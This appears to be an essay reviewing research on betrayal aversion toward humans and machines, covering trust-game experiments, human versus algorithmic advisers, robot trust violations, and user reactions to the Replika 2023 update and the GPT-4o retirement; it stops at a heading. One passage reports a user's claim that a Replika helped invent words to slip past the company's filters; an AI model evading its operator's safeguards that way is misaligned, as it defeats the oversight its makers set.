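Economists can study betrayal by measuring what people will give up to avoid it, without asking them what they would call betrayal. Betrayal aversion means disliking a loss caused by another's breach of trust more than an equal loss caused by chance. A betrayal-averse person will refuse to bet on a stranger's honesty at odds she would accept from a roulette wheel. If people feel the same way about machines, they should be warier of a program that might act against them than of one that might merely fail.

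### The price of trusting a stranger

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured aversion to betrayal with a game for two strangers. The first player can choose a safe $10 for each of them or trust the second player. If he trusts her, she chooses between $15 each and a split of $8 for him and $22 for her.

The researchers didn't ask the first player whether he would trust her. They asked for his minimum acceptable probability (MAP), the lowest chance of the good outcome at which he would take the risk. A risk-neutral player, who cares only about his average winnings, should take it once it pays at least $10 on average:

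15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10

*p* = (10 − 8) / (15 − 8) = 2/7, or about 0.29

Players had a reason to state their MAP honestly. The researchers calculated the share of second players in the session who had chosen the even split. If that share was at least as high as a first player's MAP, his own partner's choice determined his earnings. Otherwise, he got the safe $10. If he overstated his MAP, he could miss a risk he wanted to take, and if he understated it, he could end up taking one he didn't want. His answer also shouldn't depend on how honest he thinks strangers are, because he is only stating how good the odds would have to be for him to take the risk.

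For comparison, other players faced the same amounts, but the outcome depended on chance. In one version, a marble drawn from an urn determined whether the player got $15 or $8, and nobody else was involved. In another, the draw also determined whether a passive second person got $15 or $22, so that envy or generosity could affect the answer as it might in the trust game.

On average, players demanded a 0.54 chance of a good outcome when another person decided. They demanded 0.32 when chance decided for two people and 0.37 when it decided for one. The difference between 0.54 and 0.32 is statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), although the two groups had only 31 and 29 players. Of the 31 second players, who made the decision, 9 (29%) chose the even split.

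A rough calculation turns this gap into money. Suppose that the bad outcome feels to a player as if it were worth *b* dollars instead of 8. His MAP is then (10 − *b*) / (15 − *b*), and solving for *b* gives:

a person decides: MAP 0.54, *b* ≈ 4.1

chance decides for two people: MAP 0.32, *b* ≈ 7.6

If the averages describe a typical player and that player values each dollar equally, getting $8 after a betrayal feels about $3.50 worse than getting $8 after an unlucky draw.

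All the players were students in the Boston area, and the researchers ran the games in separate sessions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later studied six countries, including China, Oman and Turkey, and found in *Betrayal Aversion* that MAPs were generally higher for a person than for chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, slightly less than the 22 points in the first study.

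People may also demand better odds because they dislike giving up control or having to judge a stranger's character. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that their data can't distinguish these motives from betrayal aversion. They point instead to experiments in which employers paid to punish workers who had repaid their trust with poor effort. Punishment makes sense as a response to betrayal, but it doesn't restore control.

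Something like this aversion can occur even when no one is there to betray anyone. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) describes an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which people chose between two airbags. With one, a driver in a serious crash has a 2% chance of dying. With the other, the chance is 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself kills a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only 32.6% chose the second airbag, although it nearly halves the risk. Presumably nobody thought the airbag had motives, but people seem to find it especially bad when a thing that should protect them causes the harm.

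### A human adviser and an algorithm

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, people's outcomes depended on either another person or a draw from an urn. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) added a decision-making machine and asked whether people are as averse to betrayal by an algorithm as by a human expert. Kormylo's dissertation contains an earlier, more detailed version of the study.

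The 275 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, joined a video call and played an investment game for real money. In each of 40 rounds, they either chose how much to put into a risky asset or let an adviser choose. For each participant, the adviser was either an algorithm or Brandon, a business student whom the experimenter introduced on the call. Brandon passed on the same algorithm's recommendations, so the advice was equally good in both cases. Everyone learned that people who used the adviser earned more on average.

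After ten rounds, one group read that there was a small chance the adviser would intentionally invest too much, even when he or it wasn't confident that the market was good (the risk of betrayal). Another group read that the adviser might make an accidental error, and the rest got no warning. The table shows the share of the remaining 30 rounds in which participants used the adviser.

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
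|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental error | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Intentional over-investment | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about intentional over-investment reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points (*p* = 0.023) and didn't reduce use of the algorithm. Kormylo's dissertation also reports a direct test of this difference, which Kegel and Ghanem's abstract on androids and humanoids does not. The warning's effect differed by about 21 points between the human and the algorithm (*p* = 0.031). When Kormylo adjusted for participants' gender, education, investing experience and similar characteristics, the difference shrank to 18 points and was significant only at a looser threshold than the usual one.

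A second experiment, with 123 students and a different human adviser, gave a similar result. The warning reduced use of the human by 12 points (*p* = 0.09), and its effect again differed by 20 points between the human and the algorithm (*p* = 0.026). The finding that people respond differently to the two advisers therefore seems fairly reliable, but the size of the aversion to the human is less certain.

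Kormylo and colleagues report that avoiding the human adviser reduced participants' earnings by 20%. In the dissertation, this is a loss of $2.15 from an average of $10.29, which is not statistically significant at the conventional threshold (*p* = 0.072). The students lost almost the same amount, with stronger statistical evidence, but this was only about 11% of their earnings because they earned more to begin with.

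The dissertation also suggests that participants were briefly averse to betrayal by the algorithm. The estimates for the first ten rounds after the warning don't support this, since they imply that the warning reduced use of the algorithm by less than one point.

People may have been unconcerned about the algorithm because they didn't mind being betrayed by it, or because they didn't see over-investment by an algorithm as betrayal. At the end of the game, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they had been concerned about feeling betrayed, which gives some indication of the reason. The warning raised the average for the human adviser from about 2.7 to 3.6. For the algorithm, the average was 3.1 without the warning and 2.8 with it. Apparently the warning made people more concerned about betrayal only when it was about the human adviser.

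This favours the second explanation, and the wording of the on-screen reminder may be partly responsible. It said only that the adviser would occasionally over-invest when the market wasn't clearly good, which sounds like putting his own interests first if the adviser is a person but can sound like a mere setting if it is a program. Participants might have reacted differently if they had read that the algorithm's maker earned a commission on every dollar invested. Still, participants advised by the algorithm gave answers near the middle of the scale, so they didn't all dismiss the idea of feeling betrayed by it.

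The choice to use an adviser is also a less exact measure than a MAP, because it depends on how often participants expected the adviser to over-invest and how much they thought this would cost them. The warning specified neither. The group warned about errors was meant to address this, but a participant could reasonably expect a selfish decision to cost more than an error. Some of those who avoided Brandon may just have been trying to protect their money.

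### When seeming more like an agent lowers trust

Vanneste and Puranam's theory in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* fits the difference between the advisers. They argue that perceived agency, the part of mind perception that concerns planning and choosing, affects trust in three ways. When an AI seems to have more agency, people see it as more capable, which raises trust. They also base their trust more on the AI itself and less on its designer. But they expect a breach of trust to hurt more, which lowers trust.

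According to the INSEAD Knowledge article *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, trust is relevant only if the other party could choose to harm us. Designers often give a voice assistant or a self-driving car a name, a gender and a human voice so that people will trust it. The same features may make the machine seem as if it could have chosen otherwise, and the fear of betrayal could then cancel or outweigh the benefit.

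The trust game shows how this could happen. Suppose that a betrayal costs the player *c* dollars' worth of distress in addition to the lost money. His MAP becomes:

MAP = (10 − 8 + *c*) / (15 − 8 + *c*) = (2 + *c*) / (7 + *c*)

In an invented case, a user thinks a plain program has a 45% chance of doing what she wants, and being let down by it would distress her as much as losing $1. Her minimum acceptable probability (MAP) is 3/8, or about 38%, so she uses it. The maker then gives the program a name and a warm voice. She now puts its chance at 55%, but being let down by it would distress her as much as losing $5. Her MAP rises to 7/12, or about 58%, so she stops using the program even though she thinks it is more capable than before.

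Vanneste and Puranam's paper is theoretical, so it needs experimental support. The investment game supports it only loosely, because Brandon and the algorithm differed in much more than apparent agency. For example, Brandon had a face and could be embarrassed. A closer test would give everyone the same algorithm, but add a name and voice for half of them, and see whether the warning put more people off the talking version.

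The airbags seem to be a problem for the theory because they have no agency, yet people still avoided the one that might kill them. Vanneste and Puranam could reply that when a product has little apparent agency, people mostly place their trust in its designer. On that view, drivers who feared betrayal by an airbag were thinking of the manufacturer, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they were.

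### A weak sensor or a calculated risk

People who expect a betrayal may react differently once they have been let down. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues staged a failure in a computer game and varied the reason for it. Forty-four students, nearly all Dutch, followed a partner who could detect explosives through a forest and a deserted village, scouting for enemy troops. Half the students followed a human soldier and half a four-legged robot, though a researcher secretly controlled the robot too.

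During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of the student. In one mission, the partner then said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it admitted that it had known, or now knew, that this put the student in danger.

Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on three kinds of trustworthiness: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (concern for the student's interests), and integrity (honesty and adherence to acceptable principles). The table combines the ratings for the human and the robot.

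| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Hearing about the weak sensor almost completely restored the students' belief in their partner's good intentions, but hearing that the partner had deliberately taken the risk reduced their ratings of benevolence further (*p* = 0.002). They also liked the partner less in that case, but they weren't significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

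The two explanations differ in whether the partner accepted fault, as well as in whether the failure was deliberate. "I failed to advise you correctly" sounds rather like an apology, as Kox and colleagues note, whereas the partner that chose the fast route defended its decision. Some of the recovery may therefore be due to the apology. An experiment in which the partner also said it had been wrong to choose the fast route would separate the effect of the apology from that of intent.

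The students responded to the robot much as they did to the human. After the explanation about the faster route, they rated the benevolence of both at 2.7. Kox and colleagues had expected people to judge a robot more harshly for an error and a human more harshly for a choice, partly because Hidalgo and colleagues had found that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions.

With 22 students in each group, however, a simple comparison of the two partners would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about six times in ten. The human partner was also a game character who gave recorded-sounding instructions and couldn't hear a reply, and students rated his human likeness at only 2.7 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the robot. The experiment is much better evidence that the reason for a failure matters than that the kind of partner doesn't.

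### Feelings after a failure and after a breach

Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, measured emotions directly. They paired people with a human or a robot that violated their trust through a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity. People's positive feelings fell more with a robot partner than with a human one when the partner lacked ability, but less when it lacked benevolence or integrity.

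Kox and colleagues expected this pattern but didn't find it. The two results may still be compatible, because one study measured what people believed about their partner and the other measured how they felt. A person can conclude that a robot and a human are equally unlikely to look after her, yet be more hurt by the human.

People had more negative feelings overall with a human partner, but failures of ability affected those feelings more than failures of integrity did. This suggests that a breach of faith is not always more upsetting than incompetence. Perhaps incompetence was more frustrating in the task they were doing.

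People may not always take a robot's mistakes harder, either. In Guo's (2026) master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, participants built block structures with either a person or a physically present robot. The partner made a mistake, then apologized, explained it and promised to do better. Trust fell more sharply after the human's mistake, and only trust in the robot returned to its original level. But participants had trusted the robot less to begin with, so there was less trust to lose and regain. Guo also measured trust rather than feelings, so the results are hard to compare directly with those of Alarcon and colleagues.

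### Losing trust without being betrayed

Most of these experiments measured only trust or something close to it, and a fall in trust is not the same as a judgment of betrayal. Someone who learns that a friend is a bad driver will stop accepting lifts from him, but he hasn't betrayed her. It is also possible to feel betrayed by a sister and still trust her with the house keys.

The benevolence ratings come closest to what Baier meant by relying on someone's good will. But students rated whether the partner would act in their best interest, among other statements, and they could have treated this one as a prediction. A student who has just heard that the robot puts speed before her safety should expect it to do so again. She can give the robot a low rating without thinking that it owed her anything, as she might with a sat-nav that always picks the motorway.

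A minimum acceptable probability (MAP) shows how much better the odds must be before people accept a risk, but not what they fear. The airbag experiment suggests that people will make sacrifices to avoid certain harms even when no agent is involved. If players demanded better odds from an AI than from an urn, they might think the AI could betray them, or they might be averse to the harm without seeing the AI as an agent, as with airbags.

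None of these studies seems to have measured a MAP for a machine. The trust game would have to be changed, because it tempts the second player with an extra $7 and a program has no use for money. Researchers could give the $7 to the company that made the program in one version and to nobody in another. If players demanded a MAP of about 0.54 only when the company profited, they would probably be worried about betrayal by the company. If they demanded it even when nobody profited, they would seem to be worried about the program itself, though "betrayal" might not be the right word for what they feared.

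The participants also hardly knew their partners. Kormylo assumes that betrayal hurts more when the relationship is deeper, and proposes that people feel little relationship with an algorithm. Yet Brandon was a stranger on a video call, and a session lasted about 45 minutes. People were wary of being betrayed by him after knowing him no longer than others had known the algorithm. People may expect some loyalty from any human they deal with, but might expect it from a machine only after months of use.

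## What users of Replika and other companions meant by betrayal

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a chatbot called Lily Rose and was "married" to it in the app. In early February 2023, the chatbot began to rebuff him. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self," he told Reuters reporter Anna Tong. "And what breaks my heart is that she knows it." Tong reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that many others had the same experience that month.

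Lily Rose was a Replika, a companion chatbot made by Luka. Users design a character, talk to it by text or voice, and can choose whether it is a friend, a partner or a spouse. At the time, Replika had about 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid for a subscription. Unlike participants in the trust experiments, these users had a long relationship with the machine, so their complaints show how people talk about a machine they have come to rely on.

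### The update of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) describes how Guido Scorza, a member of the authority's board, had tested the app by pretending to be eleven. When he asked his Replika about sex, it continued the conversation until a pop-up offered him more for a fee.

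At about the same time, erotic role play disappeared from the app worldwide without warning. Replikas that used to join in now answered with lines such as "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, treat the removal as a response to the Italian order. But Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Reuters that neither Italy nor investors had influenced the decision and that she wanted to set safety standards. The timing makes a connection likely but doesn't prove one.

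Kuyda also said, "We never promised any adult content." Artem Rodichev, the company's former head of AI, told Reuters that sexting had been part of the business model because it brought in subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that the company had lured anyone with promises of sex, but acknowledged briefly running ads for "NSFW" pictures. Rocha found that Replika had advertised erotic role play so heavily in the preceding months that many users complained. The dispute matters because a customer who was promised something has a better claim to have been betrayed than one who only got used to it.

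Users called the change a "lobotomy", described heartbreak and demanded refunds. Moderators of Replika's main Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version. Kuyda said that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

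### How much users had to lose

De Freitas and colleagues ran two surveys to find out how close people were to their Replikas. In the first, 101 users recruited on Reddit rated eight relationships for support, satisfaction and closeness. They rated their Replika above a close friend, a colleague and every product, and below only a close family member.

In the second survey, 120 users imagined that their Replika, their pet and five favourite products, such as a car or an app, ceased to exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, they expected to mourn the Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than any of the products. A favourite brand, for example, scored 47 (*d* = 0.57 compared with the Replika). Yet they expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing their Replika (75 for both). People apparently distinguished grief from the annoyance of losing something useful.

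Both samples came from places where enthusiasts gather, and Kuyda helped advertise the second survey. The results therefore describe committed users, so they are useful for studying what such users stand to lose but are weak evidence about the two million users as a whole.

### Posts before and after the update

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software classified each post by emotion and as positive, negative or neutral. Posts rose from 93 a day before 3 February to 374 a day afterwards. Negative posts rose from 23 a day (about 25% of the total) to 141 (about 38%).

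The share of negative posts didn't rise over the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. The difference between the two years is very large (*d* = 1.84), but it is based on daily shares of posts, which vary much less than individual people's answers. It is therefore not comparable with the effect sizes from vignette experiments.

The share of posts that mentioned a mental health problem rose fivefold, from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts), but such posts were still rare. Posts with the word "refund" increased more, from 3 to 321.

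The software sorted emotions into anger, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise, joy and neutral, so it had no category for betrayal. A post by someone who felt betrayed would have counted as angry, sad or disgusted, depending on its wording. After the update, sad posts were the most common emotional posts, at 43 a day, but they did not significantly outnumber angry posts, at 30 a day. The researchers read 100 of the posts classified as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly mentioned sadness, 60 connected it with changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described the companion as lost altogether.

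These figures leave little doubt that the update upset people on the forums. They don't show how a typical user reacted, because a crisis attracts new posters and users who didn't care had no reason to write. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran experiments.

### Is it still the same companion?

One proposed explanation for users' grief is identity discontinuity, the impression that a companion is no longer the same individual after an update. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by their morality and personality, and less by their memories or desires. Families of people with some brain diseases make similar judgments. If users apply this standard to chatbots, a Replika can seem gone when its manner changes, even if it keeps the same name and face.

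In the first of these experiments, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that their app had been updated that day. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before, while others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold towards them. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

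| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Coldness made a very large difference (partial eta squared works out at about 0.34). The option to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by 12 points (*d* = 0.44), but it raised mourning by 8 points when nothing had changed, perhaps because people suspected that the company was hiding something. About two fifths of the interaction between coldness and the option to go back therefore comes from people whose companion hadn't changed, so the option is a weaker remedy than the interaction suggests. Kuyda's solution probably helped, but these results suggest that it wouldn't have removed the grief.

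People who thought that the companion was no longer the same mourned the old one more and had a lower opinion of the product after the update. In a mediation analysis, this perceived discontinuity accounted for about 31 points of mourning and about 37 points of devaluation.

Participants answered the questions about identity, mourning and devaluation on a single page, so their answers may partly reflect one general feeling of dislike. The story also combined a change in the companion's behaviour with a rejection that hurt its user. People can grieve over a rejection while believing that the person who rejected them is the same individual as before, as divorced people often do.

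The next experiment helps separate the two. Another 302 users imagined that their companion had not changed, that it had become better at language, or that an improvement let it talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and be "deeply in love" with over 600 of them.

| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
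| In love with 600 others | 57.2 | 40.0 |

When the companion's language improved, people saw it as much less like the same individual (*d* = 1.18) but mourned only a little more (*d* = 0.36). They saw the companion with 600 other lovers as only somewhat more changed than the one with better language, yet mourned it nearly twice as much.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that discontinuity explains the mourning in both cases, but their own figures show that it isn't the whole explanation. In their model, each extra point of discontinuity goes with about 0.54 points of mourning:

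better language: 27.3 × 0.54 ≈ 15 points predicted, 7.5 observed

600 other lovers: 38.8 × 0.54 ≈ 21 points predicted, 26 observed

If two users thought their companions had changed equally, but one companion had become more articulate and the other unfaithful, the users' mourning would therefore differ by about 12 points. Users seem to care about how a change affects the relationship, as well as whether the companion is still the same one. The researchers likewise stress that social changes matter most.

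The story of the companion with many lovers came closest to betrayal in these experiments, since sexual infidelity is a standard example of betrayal among humans. But the questions covered only mourning, devaluation and identity, so nobody knows whether participants thought the companion had betrayed them, the company had, or they had simply learned something unpleasant about the product.

### Grief and betrayal can pull apart

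A user who accuses her companion of betrayal after an update must think it is still the one she knew. If it were a different individual, it couldn't have betrayed her, because she never trusted it with anything. The old companion didn't betray her either, since it only disappeared. Users who see the updated companion as a different individual should therefore grieve more and accuse the companion less, which leaves the company as the obvious one to blame.

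No one appears to have tested this. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, suggests an experiment in which researchers keep everything a user perceives the same and vary only what they tell her about its origin, for example that it is her old companion after a repair or a new copy. Ru's theory concerns robots with bodies and is largely untested, as he acknowledges, but it offers a useful distinction between how people recognize an individual, what that individual is usually like, and who it is in relation to them. The February 2023 update mostly preserved the features by which people recognized their companions. Lily Rose kept her pink hair and her name but no longer behaved like Butterworth's wife.

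The website a11y-paradise summarizes a case study by a researcher named Hollis about a user named Andrea. An update changed the speech, gender, memory and relationship status of her Replika, Xander. She refused to delete what remained of him, but she tried to get her subscription payments back. She evidently thought that he was still worth keeping and that Luka owed her money for the changes.

### Feelings of betrayal in 111 posts

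The clearest report of betrayal comes from *I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, who were looking for risks to privacy and safety. One harm they found was that unexpected changes left users feeling betrayed or abandoned, as if by a human companion. Users of r/replika, the largest Replika forum, call the mood after an update "Post Update Blues". In May 2024, the researchers collected 1,993 posts from the forum, half new and half the most popular of 2023, and analysed a random sample of 111 along with 4,401 comments.

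Henriksen and colleagues use "betrayal" to summarize these complaints. In the quotations about updates, users write about gaslighting, heartbreak, abuse and exploitation. The researchers reworded every quotation to protect the users' privacy, so readers can't tell which words the users chose. They don't report how many of the 111 posts expressed betrayal, or who the users felt had betrayed them. Two researchers divided the posts between them and checked their agreement on only four.

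The study found that after February 2023, some users were no longer sure that either Luka or their Replika had good intentions. If trust means relying on someone's good will, as Baier holds, these users were doubting two parties they had trusted, not merely reporting that the app had become unreliable.

### Blaming the companion

Some users blamed their Replika itself. They posted screenshots of chatbots turning down their advances and described the experience as sexual rejection. Henriksen and colleagues quote a user who was badly shaken when a Replika declared its love and then immediately began to talk about divorce.

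Rejection isn't the same as betrayal, though. A wife who leaves may hurt her husband terribly without having betrayed him, and few of the published posts say outright that the companion was disloyal. The best evidence that people did hold it responsible is indirect. One user quoted by Rocha begged others not to "berate" their Replikas for the filtered replies, which suggests that some users were doing so. Another assured a Replika that the messages weren't her fault. These two users had considered whether the companion was to blame and decided that it wasn't.

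Even users who said their companion had been cruel often ended up blaming Luka, the company that makes Replika. One said their Replika's treatment of them was hurtful, sometimes hostile, and close to psychological abuse, then blamed the company for failing to foresee what its update would do.

Some users also talked of "cheating on" their Replika when they recreated it in a rival app that still allowed erotic role play. It is hard to know how seriously they meant this. Rocha asked a class of nearly 20 students whether an online affair counted as infidelity, and almost all said yes. When she asked the same about an affair with a chatbot, only one was sure.

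### Blaming the company for misleading them

Many complaints against Luka would make sense even if Replika had no mind. One user complained that it was wrong to lure people into a romance with blurred messages behind a paywall and then filter out everything beyond kissing and hugging. Others called themselves "test bunnies" for the developers, or said that Luka talked about users' safety when it meant the safety of its business. Some suspected that the company only wanted their data and would get rid of them after six months.

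These users accused the company of encouraging their trust, profiting from it, and then breaking a promise. A customer might accuse a bank or a dating agency of the same things. Kuyda and Rodichev disagreed about whether Luka had made such a promise, but it had at least invited people to trust it, and it kept complete discretion over what to change.

Users can also express different feelings towards the product and the company in the same post. One user, whose post is quoted in reworded form, had trusted Replika with the deepest personal emotions and now felt a mixture of love, hatred and bitterness towards "whatever Replika is" after February. The user was angry at the people behind the app and accused them of gaslighting. Counting this as a post about betrayal by a chatbot would leave out the anger at the company.

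### The companion as a fellow victim

"It feels like they basically lobotomized my Replika," Andrew McCarroll told Reuters. "The person I knew is gone." His metaphor casts the companion as the victim and "they", the company, as the culprit. Other users said their Replikas seemed heavily drugged. One wrote that both the companion and the users seemed to have been exploited and mistreated.

Rocha explains how users arrived at this view. At the time, Replika combined text generated by a language model with scripts that the company's staff had written in advance. The generated text picked up a user's habits, such as typing "yesssss", while the scripts were formal and sometimes sounded like a lawyer. Users learned to tell the two apart and attributed the casual replies to "their" Replika and the scripts to the company, Luka. They also gave each other advice on how to help a Replika "snap out"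 of a script.

During an affectionate exchange, one user told a Replika, "I hate your creators very much." The Replika's tone suddenly turned corporate, and the user posted its reply under the title "Propaganda from Luka". In the comments, the same user described how frustrated the Replika seemed when the filters cut it off. Another user claimed that a Replika was helping to invent new words that would get past the filters.

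This division is partly right, because filters and scripts did interrupt the generated conversation. But Luka also trained and adjusted the language model that produced the affectionate replies, so those were just as much the company's product. The messages in which Butterworth's chatbot seemed to know what it had lost were also generated text. Replies often adapted to what the user had just said, so a user who had written about heartbreak was likely to get a heartbroken reply.

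Users who see their companion as a fellow victim credit it with more of a mind than those who only accuse Luka of false advertising. They think it has its own wishes and remains loyal despite what the company makes it say. Yet they don't accuse it of betrayal. Seeing a mind in a machine can thus keep people from blaming it, if they think somebody else is controlling it. The vignette experiments mostly left out this possibility, because their robots made their own decisions.

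The users may not all have believed this literally. Rocha quotes one who fell in love with a Replika while knowing intellectually that he was an algorithm. Another thanked a Replika for everything and called him "just a fantasy" in the same post. They may have been imagining a loyal companion as people imagine a character in a novel, which Peters suggests some people do when they call a chatbot conscious. Even so, the fantasy affected how they dealt with the company, since they paid for subscriptions and cancelled them.

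Nobody has counted how often users accused the companion and how often they accused the company. De Freitas and colleagues found that 38% of negative posts contained at least one word from a list that included "refund", "company" and "Luka" but also "rejection". The figure therefore includes both demands for money back and complaints about a cold companion.

### When Soulmate closed

The Soulmate app shut down in 2023, and its companions disappeared with it. A man whom Scientific American calls Mike lost his companion, Anne. "I hope she can come back," he told Jaime Banks, who also conducted the interviews about ChatGPT's bad behaviour.

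*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes Banks's study of Soulmate users, who described losing their companions as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who thought the companion could exist apart from the app tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to Soulmate grieved for it as dead.

In this summary, betrayal isn't among the main ways that users described the loss. That fits what happened, because a companion that vanishes with its app never turns cold, while a user who keeps talking to Replika gets cold replies every day. Of the three descriptions, only "departure" could make the companion responsible, and even that needn't be a reproach. Users could still have felt betrayed by the company for closing the app, but a company that shuts down a whole product seems harder to accuse of tampering with somebody.

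Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) note in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has designed an ending for relationships with chatbots, so users get no closure. A farewell or some notice might not reduce users' grief much, but it would remove one reason for resenting the company.

### The protest over GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a companion app like Replika. Within hours, though, users were posting petitions and testimonials on X under #keep4o. In response, OpenAI restored the model as an option within days. It later set the final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*.

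Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Two thirds of the posts did neither, so grief for the model was less common in the movement than its best-known quotations suggest.

A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". This is a clear case of identity discontinuity, because the student describes the friend as dead and replaced by something else, but doesn't blame the friend. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users also called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", but these are complaints about a stranger's manners, not accusations that a friend was disloyal.

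In one post that Lai reproduces, a user asks people not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." The user excuses both models and blames the company, much as Replika users excused their companions and blamed Luka. But unlike the Replika users, who were excusing the companion that had hurt them, this user was excusing the earlier model's replacement.

Many of the protesters' complaints against OpenAI were about choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, calling this a basic right. Another compared the company to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate. Somebody who used GPT-4o as a creative partner complained that losing it without notice was a blow to business. A user can make this last complaint after only relying on the model, without trusting it as a friend. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) similarly codes trust and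 a continuing relationship as one kind of reason for keeping GPT-4o, and users' rights, such as a right to proper notice, as another.

Lai argues that removing users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Her evidence is that words for lost choice and words for rights tended to appear in the same posts, though she notes that this doesn't establish a cause. Her analysis also can't isolate betrayal, because she searched for words of grief, attachment and betrayal together. A post that mourned a friend and one that accused OpenAI of treachery would fall into the same category.

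The three cases suggest that what happens to the companion affects whom people accuse. When it stays and turns cold, they may blame it, though many excuse it. When it disappears or another model replaces it, they have almost no one to blame but the company. The comparison is loose because the apps, the years and the researchers' methods all differed. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of several such events by Do, Yuan and colleagues, provides some evidence that what happens to the companion affects how users react. Expressions of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more when users could no longer continue their relationship with an established companion, which the researchers distinguish from whether the service was still technically available. However, the study is about distress, which doesn't show whom people hold responsible.

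### Whether anyone asked users who betrayed them

None of the studies described here appears to have asked users directly whether they had been betrayed, and by whom. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed users but asked about closeness, disappointment, mourning, devaluation and identity. Henriksen and colleagues, Rocha, and Lai read what people had already posted. According to Lai's summary of another study of the Replika update, users felt grief and betrayal and compared the loss of erotic role play to their companion's death. But the summary doesn't separate betrayal by the companion from betrayal by the provider.

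Lai studied only people who had chosen to post. The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and she notes that people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief or outrage. A post that accuses Luka of lying is partly an attempt to make Luka change its mind, and blaming the company is a more sensible tactic than blaming the chatbot, which can't restore a feature. Reddit users who blamed their companions also risked being told off, as the plea not to "berate" Replikas shows. Users may therefore have blamed their companions more in private than in public.

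Researchers could settle much of this with interviews or a survey, asking people who have lived through an update to complete the sentence "I felt betrayed by …" in their own words and to say whether the companion could have acted differently. They could also add the question to the experiment about a cold companion, telling some participants that the company had installed a filter and others that the companion had changed through its conversations with the user, without anyone intervening. If the first group accused the company and the second accused the companion, users would be attributing betrayal to whoever they thought had made the choice. If both groups accused the company, that would suggest that even people who love a chatbot don't think it can betray them.

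## What ordinary usage shows about calling an AI aligned or misaligned

Replika users who spoke of betrayal were accusing someone, either the companion or the company. An AI researcher could have called the updated chatbot misaligned with its users' wishes without accusing either, just as mechanics call a car's wheels misaligned without judging the wheels' character. If researchers use the word this way, it means something like "faulty", and studies of how people attribute intentions to robots have little bearing on it. Those studies would matter a great deal if "misaligned", like "betrayed", applied only to the conduct of something that can act for reasons.

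### Between a fault and a betrayal

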